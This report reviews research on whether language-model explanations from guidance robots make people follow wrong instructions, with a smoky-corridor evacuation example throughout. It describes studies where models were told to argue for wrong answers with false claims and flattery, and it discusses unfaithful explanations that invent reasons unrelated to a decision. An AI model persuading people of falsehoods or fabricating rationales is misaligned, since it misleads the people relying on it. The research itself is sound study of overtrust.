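# Fluent explanations and overtrust in robots that guide people

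## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Guidance robots tell or show people where to go, such as out of a burning building, across a hospital, or to the right airport gate. A robot can do this with a pointing arm or a recorded phrase, but a growing number speak through a large language model, a program trained on text to produce fluent sentences. Such a program can give a reason for any instruction as easily as it gives the instruction. Researchers in human-robot interaction were already worried about overtrust, which is people depending on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and fluent explanations might make it worse.

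Suppose a woman comes out of a meeting room into a smoky corridor on the fourth floor of an office block and can see neither stairwell. A robot tells her, "Take the east stairs, the west stairs are too hot." The robot is wrong, because the fire is under the east stairs and the west stairs are cool and clear. If it had said only "Take the east stairs", it would have been just as wrong. The question is whether more people go east when the robot adds that the west stairs are too hot.

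In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) think language models show real promise for explaining a robot's behaviour as it happens, but warn that the models' errors can produce "misleading, yet convincing, explanations". The paper is a position paper and does not measure how convincing those explanations are. For *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots with language models and listed overtrust among eleven open challenges. They argue that overtrust is most serious where a robot's apparent confidence hides its uncertainty.

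Texas A&M Engineering's *Meet the AI Robot Dog Built to Save Lives* describes an existing four-legged search-and-rescue robot whose language model processes camera images, chooses routes and responds to voice commands. The article is promotional and doesn't mention the robot talking with people in danger. Still, a robot that chooses routes with a language model would need little further development to justify them aloud.

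### What she thinks and what she does

Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues complain in *Overtrusting robots* that the field has no shared framework for overtrust, and the terms do vary from paper to paper. The corridor example helps to define overtrust.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of physically assistive robots, similarly follows the organisational researcher Roger Mayer and his co-authors in defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The woman in the corridor is vulnerable because she cannot check the stairs from where she stands, and a bad choice could kill her.

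Overtrust is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) splits it into two misjudgements, which can occur together. A person underestimates either the loss if the robot is wrong or the chance that it is wrong. The six extra words plausibly lead her to underestimate the chance. "Too hot" sounds like a measurement, so she may picture a thermometer on every landing when the robot has one camera and an old floor plan.

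Trust is a state of mind, while compliance means doing what the robot says, whether or not one believes it. A person might doubt a robot that directs her to the east stairs but go there anyway because three colleagues just did. Reliance is narrower than compliance and means using the system's answer in one's own decision. If she was heading for the east stairs before the robot spoke, she complies without relying on it. Experimenters can separate compliance from reliance by recording people's first choice, giving them the system's answer, and recording their second choice. The switch rate is the share of people who first disagreed with the system and then adopted its answer.

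Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer or instruction, and it can happen without overtrust. Suppose a robot has been right in 95 fires out of 100 and a person trusts it to exactly that degree. If she follows it the wrong way today, that is overreliance, but following it may still have been a sensible bet. One person's wrong turn is therefore weak evidence of overtrust. If she rates the robot as trustworthy on a questionnaire, we still don't know whether she would have followed it.

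### Where the robot's sentence comes from

A language-model robot uses a large language model to produce its speech and sometimes its plans. Wang and colleagues find three common ways of giving the model input it can read. Designers can write facts about the building into the prompt, the standing text that sets the model's role and limits. Separate programs can turn sensor data into words, such as object labels or a temperature. A model that accepts images can also take the camera picture directly. The model then generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it.

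Some part of the system also decides what to do. *RoboThink* (2026) lists ways language models take part in this decision: choosing from a set of skills, writing control code, or sending verbal instructions to a lower-level controller that has learned to follow them. Whether the spoken reason has anything to do with the decision depends on how the parts of the system are connected.

*From Woofs to Words* (Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic guide dog built for blind users. The robot is a favourable case because the reasons it gives are figures its planner computed. Speech recognition turns the user's request into text. A prompt gives the language model the role of a guide dog, lists the places it may go, and sets the format of its replies. If the user says "I'm thirsty", a conventional planning program works out a route to each suitable place, with the number of doors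 and the travel time. The language model then tells the user that the route to the kitchen has one door and takes about three minutes, while the route to the water fountain has no doors and takes about one minute. If the reply breaks the format or names no valid place, the system substitutes a stock sentence. A corridor robot built this way would say "too hot" because its planner had added a penalty to the west stairs.

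Designers don't have to do it that way. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model a description of the robot's last five minutes and tells it to answer "as if you were the robot". The model uses that description to narrate events after they have happened.

To test how accurate a robot's explanations are, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, staged 20 situations with a home robot, most of them failures, and collected 180 explanations from each of several systems. A single language model that read all the logs named the true cause in 73% of cases and stated something false in 28%. Another system merged the output of several explaining programs. When asked about coffee that never arrived, it correctly said that the robot had been on its charger, but also reported a planning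 mistake that had never happened. The team's own design, which first picks the explainer best suited to the question, named the true cause in 97% of cases and stated something false in 7%. The comparison between designs is more informative than the percentages themselves, because every system used the same small model, which runs on a home graphics card, and the percentages may not hold for stronger models.

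Letting one model both decide and explain does not close the gap. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, the explanation is a further computation that starts from the answer already given, and it may never touch whatever produced that answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes this as two functions:

Y = f(X, U₁)  and  Z = g(X, Y, U₂)

X is the prompt, Y is the decision, Z is the explanation, and the two U terms stand for hidden influences such as the model's habits and random variation. Because the decision is an input to the explanation, g can start from "east stairs" and produce a plausible reason for going east, regardless of what led f to that decision.

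In this report, an explanation means the reasons given for an answer or instruction, whether or not they describe how the system reached it. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) contrasts faithful explanations with plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people.

A researcher can test whether an explanation is faithful, at least one factor at a time, by adding a single fact to the prompt and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that fact. For example, the researcher could add a note to the corridor robot's prompt that a cleaning cart blocks the west door. If the robot switches from west to east but its explanation mentions heat and not the cart, the explanation fails the test.

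Results from tests of this general kind are mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, so they carry information about the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that each doubling of model size is associated with a gain of 12 percentage points in faithfulness, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that the link with size no longer holds above a modest level of ability. The two use different measures, which may fully explain the disagreement.

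There is more direct evidence from machines that move. Some robot models write out their reasoning before they act, and Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested what happens when someone corrects that text. In a driving model, the corrections reduced collisions from 15.3% to 10.7% on a set of difficult simulated drives. In a robot-arm model, they barely mattered. When that model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise did not detectably move, though in some of those cases it may not have needed to, such as when it was already closed. The arm completed 90 of 100 tasks with gibberish in place of the reasoning and 86 with its own reasoning, a difference well within chance. The reasoning in these tests was internal notes rather than speech to a bystander,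 but a robot that read such notes aloud would sound as if it were explaining itself.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can produce reasoning that is perfectly consistent with its actions while computing those actions without using that reasoning. A match between words and actions is therefore not enough, and the paper's standard is that the stated reason must cause the action. If a car changes lane "because of the fallen tree", then it should drive straight on once the tree is gone.

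A faithful explanation can also be false. If a faulty sensor on the west landing reads 90 degrees and the planner avoids those stairs, "The west stairs are too hot" is a faithful explanation of a wrong instruction. If the robot instead prefers the east stairs because most of its examples ended there, and the language model makes up the heat as the reason, the same sentence is unfaithful. The woman hears the same six words in both cases, so an experimenter can study their effect with a scripted sentence and no language model. Faithfulness still matters because it affects whether the explanations of real robots contain clues to their errors. A faithful robot with a bad sensor might say which landing the reading came from, and the woman could go and feel the door.

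### Three comparisons that look alike

Claims that explanations "increase overtrust" can rest on any of three comparisons, which can give different answers. In the hypothetical example below, large numbers of people in the corridor are each randomly given either the bare instruction or the instruction with a reason. All percentages are invented.

| Share who obey (invented figures) | Bare instruction | With a reason | Effect of the reason |
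|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, wrong guidance | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Robot, right guidance | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| Wall screen, wrong guidance | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

The top row compares wrong guidance given with a reason to wrong guidance given without one, which is the question about the six words. In the invented data the answer is yes, by 15 points. An experiment can show this only if it includes a group that hears the bare instruction. Without that group, if 75% of people follow a robot into danger after hearing its reason, the cause could be the robot, the smoke or ordinary politeness. A careful experimenter might add a third group that hears a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but adds no relevant information, such as "because I am a robot". This separates the effect of the reason's content from the effect of a longer sentence.

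**Discrimination with and without reasons.** Discrimination is how much more often people follow guidance when it is right than when it is wrong. With bare instructions it is 80 − 60 = 20 points, and with reasons it is 95 − 75 = 20 points. Reasons here make people more likely to follow guidance, whether it is right or wrong, but no better or worse at telling the two apart. If the figures with reasons were instead 98% for right guidance and 65% for wrong, overreliance would still be up by 5 points, but discrimination would rise to 33 points. From the same data, one team could correctly report that explanations increase overreliance and another that they help people judge guidance. An experiment in which the robot is always right or always wrong cannot measure discrimination.

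**The effect of reasons from a robot against their effect from a screen or speaker.** Embodied guidance means instructions given on the spot by a robot with a body, and it may carry a weight of its own. In the table people obey the robot more than the screen, 60% against 40%, before anyone has given a reason. That is an effect of the robot. Whether the body makes *reasons* more powerful is a difference between two differences:

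(75 − 60) − (55 − 40) = 0

Here the robot's body does not amplify the effect of its reasons. It would have if the screen's reason had raised obedience only from 40% to 45%, because the robot's reason raised it from 60% to 75%, and the difference would be 15 − 5 = 10 points. Testing for this requires four groups, a robot and a screen, each with and without reasons. Comparing only a robot that gives reasons (75%) with a screen that gives none (40%) cannot separate the effect of the body from the effect of the reasons.

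Subtracting percentages and comparing odds can give opposite results. Suppose 90% of people obey the robot when it gives no reason and 97% when it gives one, while the screen goes from 40% to 55% as before. By subtraction, the reason has a smaller effect for the robot, 7 points against 15. But it multiplies the odds of obeying (the share who obey divided by the share who refuse) by about 3.6 for the robot and 1.8 for the screen, so by odds its effect is larger for the robot. Both scales are valid, but an experimenter has to choose one before seeing the data. It is better still to find a situation in which a fair number of people refuse when no reason is given, because if nearly everyone already obeys the robot, a reason can't raise that share by much.

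## Do written explanations from language models make people accept wrong answers?

In most experiments where people answered questions on a screen with help from a language model, they accepted wrong answers more often when an explanation came with them. These experiments provide the clearest measurements of the effect, although nobody in them was in danger. The increase was usually under ten percentage points for a written paragraph and larger when the model argued for its answer in conversation. Explanations also made people accept more right answers, often by a wider margin, so an explanation can mislead more people and still leave them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

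### A paragraph of reasons

Before language models wrote the explanations, research hinted that some explanations could make people accept wrong answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time when it came without an explanation, 70.9% when the system gave a predicted outcome as its explanation, and 62.5% when it listed the features behind its advice.

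Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared a language model's answers with and without explanations. In their main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta offered an answer to each question. Its responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether an explanation followed, and whether there were links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations, one per question, and wasn't told during the task whether Theta was right.

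In mid-2024, the team asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They then deleted the reasons to make the bare versions, so the two versions of each answer differ only in the reasons, like the robot's two possible instructions in the corridor.

| Share who gave the same answer as Theta | Bare answer | With explanation | With sources | With both |
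|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Discrimination (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points. That gap could easily be chance, since each of the two percentages compared is based on 308 answers. When responses with and without sources are pooled, agreement was 73.2% for wrong answers without an explanation and 79.9% for wrong answers with one. This gap of nearly 7 points, based on twice as many answers, is unlikely to be chance.

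These figures measure how often people agreed with Theta, not how often they switched to its answer, because nobody recorded an answer before seeing Theta's. Some of the people who agreed would have picked the same answer alone, so Theta did not cause all of the 78% agreement with the wrong answers it gave without an explanation. The comparison is still valid, since the same should be true with and without an explanation.

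The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions. They tested 32 on a separate group of 50 people and kept twelve that fewer than half answered correctly, which is worse than chance. The wrong answers to such questions sound right, so when Theta gave answers without explanations, people agreed more often with the wrong ones than with the right ones. This choice of questions largely accounts for the negative discrimination in the table. It also left little room for an explanation to do harm, because 78% of people already agreed with the wrong answers without one. A good explanation might increase agreement more when the error is less tempting.

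Explanations had much bigger effects on what people thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well Theta had justified its wrong answers at 2.81 without an explanation and 5.51 with one. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52, so people rated the reasons for wrong answers about as highly as the reasons for right ones. When Theta was wrong, explanations also raised people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.92 to 5.47.

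Explanations also cut the share of people who wanted to ask Theta anything further, from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. Some of this drop is harmless, since an explanation may already answer the question a person would have asked. But the woman in the corridor has few ways to check the robot other than asking how it knows, so if an explanation stops her from asking, that could matter more than a few points of extra agreement.

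### How much the bare answer does

A language model's wrong answer can persuade people even without an explanation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 589 people that separated the effect of the answer from the effect of its explanation. People rated how true a statement was from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", while others saw the verdict followed by "because" and a reason. The researchers had GPT-3, now a very old model, complete both "This is true because" and "This is false because" for every statement, so half of the verdicts and reasons were wrong.

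A wrong verdict given without a reason raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. By these estimates, the verdict alone accounts for about 70% of the total shift in both cases.

The paper's title refers to another finding, that misleading explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This finding is weaker evidence about explanations, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and because people who already lean towards the truth can change their beliefs less in response to an honest explanation.

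Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people in five experiments answered difficult questions and were free to decline to answer. The researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong. When the advice was available, hardly anyone declined. People with the advice were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

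### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An explanation could still be worth having if it helped people more with right answers than it hurt them with wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who know enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw a model's answers to eight problems, four of them answered correctly, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

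The study had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second saw the model's reasoning trace, the long working text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of that text. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, written afterwards to defend the answer, and the fifth read a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Discrimination (points) |
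|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 74.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 15.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 46.9% | 67.7% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the raw reasoning trace helped as much as the two-sided explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

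People who read traces or two-sided explanations accepted more right answers. Those who read two-sided explanations also rejected more wrong ones, as one would want from a safety instruction, while those who read traces accepted about as many wrong ones as before. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a 7-point difference between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. So could the 4-point rise in wrong answers accepted with one-sided explanations. The increases of about 14 points in right answers accepted, with traces and one-sided explanations, are harder to attribute to chance. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger trial.

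The study's measure of "false trust" is also easy to misread. It is the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong, whereas overreliance is the share of *wrong* answers that people accepted. False trust was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3%, and lower for the one-sided explanation, at 43.9%, even though people who read the one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers. They also accepted so many more right answers that the wrong ones made up a smaller share of all the answers they accepted.

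SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another case in which the first conclusion was stronger than the data supported. In an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of a model's errors when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it instead gave the probability that the answer was right. The first version of the paper called this a "persuasion paradox". A revision in August 2026 kept the percentages but dropped the phrase, and reported that the differences among the four kinds of support tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The two percentages also compare an explanation with a probability, so they don't show whether people catch fewer errors with an explanation than with the answer alone.

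Readers are poor judges of where an explanation came from. In Palod's experiment, a second model that had played no part in answering the problems wrote the one-sided explanations. People still said these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace, which the answering model had generated while working towards its answer. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers. People would probably mistake a robot's made-up reason for a real one just as easily.

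### Clues that an answer is wrong

Links to sources were the most useful addition in Kim's experiment. Without an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so anyone who followed them had a good chance of finding the error, but 189 of the 308 people clicked on none. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers, bringing it back up to 76.9%.

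People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One was for the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. They agreed with 73.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradictory explanation was no more persuasive than none. But with only three such questions, people may have doubted those answers for some other reason.

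Danry's team found a similar effect of bad logic. People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points on the five-point scale, when the AI's reasons did not support its verdict. The researchers detected no difference for true headlines that the AI called false.

A careful reader can find both kinds of clue in the text. But "The west stairs are too hot" contains no contradiction or gap in logic, so the woman would have to go and look at the stairs to find out whether it is wrong.

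### Arguing for the answer in conversation

People in these experiments read a fixed text. A robot with a language model can also answer objections, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such answers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their third experiment, with 420 psychology students, comes closest of these studies to comparing an instruction given alone with one supported by reasons, because it started from questions on which people already had a firm view.

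The students first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. An assistant then suggested answers to five of the questions, and the students answered those again. Half of the students chatted with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes per question. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as it could and allowed it to make false claims. The other half saw only the message "The correct answer is" followed by the answer.

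The last of the five questions was always the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always recommended the wrong answer to it. Every student started out disagreeing with the assistant, so anyone who ended up agreeing had changed their answer. After a conversation with the assistant, 42% of students gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% after the bare message.

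| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students told the correct answers? | Switched after bare message | Switched after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 25% | 67% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 6% | 21% |
| Always right | No | 19% | 38% |
| Always wrong | No | 16% | 48% |

Conversation was more persuasive in all four rows, by between 15 and 42 points. That is far more than the effect of a written paragraph in Kim's experiment. One likely cause is that few of Jones's students would give up a confident answer because of a bare message, which left many who could still be persuaded by an argument.

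But the 25-point average difference includes the effects of more than reasons. Conversation also let the model respond to each student's objections and build some rapport. Across the experiments, flattery was the only tactic in the model's first message that was associated with success. The instructions also described the source of the hint differently, as "an experimental AI assistant" to the bare-message group and only as "an advisor" to students in conversation. A robot that gives only one short reason offers much less than a five-minute debate, so its effect might be well below 25 points. No group in the experiment received the answer with a single written reason, so the experiment did not measure that effect directly.

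Conversation helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. On the first four questions, among students who did not learn the correct answers and who disagreed with the assistant, a bare message persuaded 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversation persuaded 81% and 48%. It raised overreliance by 16 points, but it raised discrimination, the gap between the right and wrong rates, by 40 points, from −7 to +33. The contrast is large, although the researchers had not planned this analysis and the right and wrong arguments came from assistants with different records. Conversation may have had this effect because it is easier to make a good case for a right answer than for a wrong one.

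That advantage seems to depend on what the listener already knows. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that a model was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth if the listener was 90% confident in the opposite view, but only about 1 point more if the listener was 50% confident. DHInsights describes a study of physicians with a similar pattern. Explanations did not make the doctors' diagnoses significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone had, but they did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. A visitor on the fourth floor who has never seen either stairwell is more like the listener who was 50% confident, so a true reason and a false one might persuade her about equally.

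### Track records, feedback and human advisers

The same table shows that an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded only 21% of students in conversation on the fifth question if they had seen the correct answer after each one. Without that feedback, it persuaded 48%, and an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 38%. The difference between those last two figures is within chance, so the conversations alone seem to have taught students almost nothing about which assistant to believe.

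The preceding experiments gave a similar result on questions where students were least sure of their answers. With feedback, assistants that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Students relied heavily on the assistant from the first question and did so less only after they saw it make mistakes.

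Feedback can also lead people to accept wrong answers. The 67% in the table is the share of students who gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of because an assistant that had been right four times argued for a wrong one. A hospital robot that has led a nurse to the right ward every day for a year has earned the same kind of trust, and it would still have that trust when it made its first serious mistake. A visitor who first meets a robot during a fire is more like the students without feedback, since she will learn whether it was right only after she has followed its directions.

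In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. People advised by the model ended up with its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for people advised by a human. Those figures include cases where the adviser was right or the person had agreed from the start. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer that the person disagreed with on the final question, the model succeeded 63% of the time and the humans 33%.

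The human advisers were participants who had drawn their positions at random and knew no more about the questions than the people they advised. The model's messages were about four times as long as theirs. The experiment shows that a language model can be more persuasive than a stranger about a physics puzzle, but not whether it would be more persuasive than a trained fire warden.

### Explanations in practical judgements

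Quiz questions are very different from guidance, but a few studies have used tasks closer to real work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale made evaluators rely more on the model during rapid screening, which the researchers describe as imposing a high mental load.

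Evaluators were also more inclined to follow the model's wrong recommendations when it explained them, according to a Computerworld report excerpted in APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* notes that "wrong" here means contrary to the opinion of four human experts, who can misjudge a new idea too. The result is still useful because the evaluators were experienced and working quickly, and neither their experience nor their speed seems to have protected them.

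A large experiment on classification tasks, summarised in PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, also found that people relied more on a model when it gave explanations, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate than when they saw only its predictions. However, some experiments have found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check.

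*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested wrong explanations for right answers, whereas the studies above tested explanations for wrong answers. The 160 participants, in four groups of 40, sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group had no help, another saw GPT-4o's classification, and the other two saw the classification with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. The classification was always right. The incorrect explanations described features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style.

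Everyone then classified six more buildings without help. People who had read incorrect explanations did worse on these, and they had also done worse while the AI was still giving them the right answers. They had evidently learned from the explanations rather than just copying the answers. A robot could likewise teach people something false while sending them the right way. Suppose it directs a visitor to a safe east staircase because "the west stairs are too hot", when the west stairs are cool. She gets out, but she may warn the next person away from a clear exit.

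## Why does a good-sounding reason for a wrong answer persuade?

People might accept a wrong answer because it comes with something that sounds like a reason, whatever the reason says, but experiments support this only weakly. They might also take in the reason without checking it because checking takes effort, and experiments give much better support to the idea that effort matters. Or they might carry over a rule of thumb from dealing with other people, that someone who is wrong usually struggles to give a good reason. This could explain why language models in particular mislead people, but the evidence for it is indirect.

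### Does an empty reason work?

The best-known evidence that empty reasons persuade people comes from an experiment at a library copying machine in New York. In Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. A third of them heard only the request. Another third also heard a placebic explanation, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine. The rest heard the request with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

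| Share who let the experimenter go first | Request only | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |
| Both combined | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer's team concluded that people habitually agree to a small favour when given a reason, without listening to what the reason is. For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, which suggests that people were listening.

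This conclusion is based on very small samples. Nine of 15 people agreed to the small favour when given no reason, and 14 of 15 agreed when given the empty one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this 33-point gap has a standard error (the typical variation due to chance) of 14 points. With both sizes of favour combined, the gap is 12.5 points and the standard error is 11, so the gap could easily be chance. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

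Folkes (1984), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, a partial replication, did not reproduce the 1978 result, though the conditions and wording were not all the same. People at copying machines agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so the content of the reason mattered. Langer's team replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". As Gelman points out, that is a much weaker claim than the popular one that any reason will do.

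Even if the 1978 result is real, it is unclear which row of the table applies to a fire. The woman in the corridor has a lot at stake, which should make her listen to the content of the robot's explanation, but following the robot takes no more effort than ignoring it.

Experiments with computers haven't settled the matter. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch anyway. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, but four of the ten who read a placebic (uninformative) explanation did, as did four of the ten who read a real one.

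However, part of the placebic explanation was relevant. According to it, the recommended meal would give "the best result" "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The part about the algorithm adds nothing, but the claim about the result is relevant because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her results too much. The four people who chose the salad after reading this explanation said they wanted the best result for her, so the claim may have persuaded them.

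A bogus explanation has plenty of content, but none of it relates to how the system reached its answer. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw predictions from a pretend AI that was right half the time. Half of them also saw explanations that ChatGPT had built around randomly chosen lines of the lyrics.

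The explanations did not make people follow the AI more. When the AI contradicted a correct guess, people switched to its wrong answer 9% of the time without an explanation and 7% with one. People who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The group with explanations also guessed better before seeing any, 70% correct against 63%, so its members had less reason to switch.

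*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews other experiments with placebic explanations, and their results are just as mixed. In one, the explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

Poor reasons can even reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. This fits Danry and colleagues' finding that illogical reasons were less effective at making people believe false headlines.

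If reasons persuade mainly because people accept them without thinking, people who tend to think twice should resist them better. Danry and colleagues measured that tendency with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and found no sign that high scorers resisted misleading explanations better than low scorers. People who trusted AI more also gave more weight to its wrong verdicts when it gave no reason, but adding a reason had no detectably greater effect on them than on others. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it more after a misleading explanation. These results are only modest evidence against unthinking acceptance as the main cause, because a real difference could have gone undetected.

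### Checking takes effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it and often accepted the answer.

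The team tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Each person saw mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested which exit was the real one. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not detectably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance. Solving a maze that size is slow, and tracing a highlighted path is much quicker. A later study in the series found the same benefit with 114 new people. It also found that people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

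Another explanation was a written list of steps, such as "left, left, up, right". The list contained the same mistake as the highlighted path, but people had to match each word to a move on the maze to find it. People who read the list accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. This is also evidence against the idea that any reason is enough to persuade people, because then the list should have led people to accept more wrong exits than no explanation did.

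The researchers then made the mistake obvious by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. With so few people, the true rate may be somewhat above zero, but this result and the larger studies together refute the claim that explanations always increase overreliance.

The researchers designed these explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model's explanation for a wrong exit can lack this warning, because it can describe a plausible route without mentioning the wall that blocks it.

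A simplified version of the trade-off, which assumes that checking always reveals a mistake, is that a person should check when

chance the answer is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of checking

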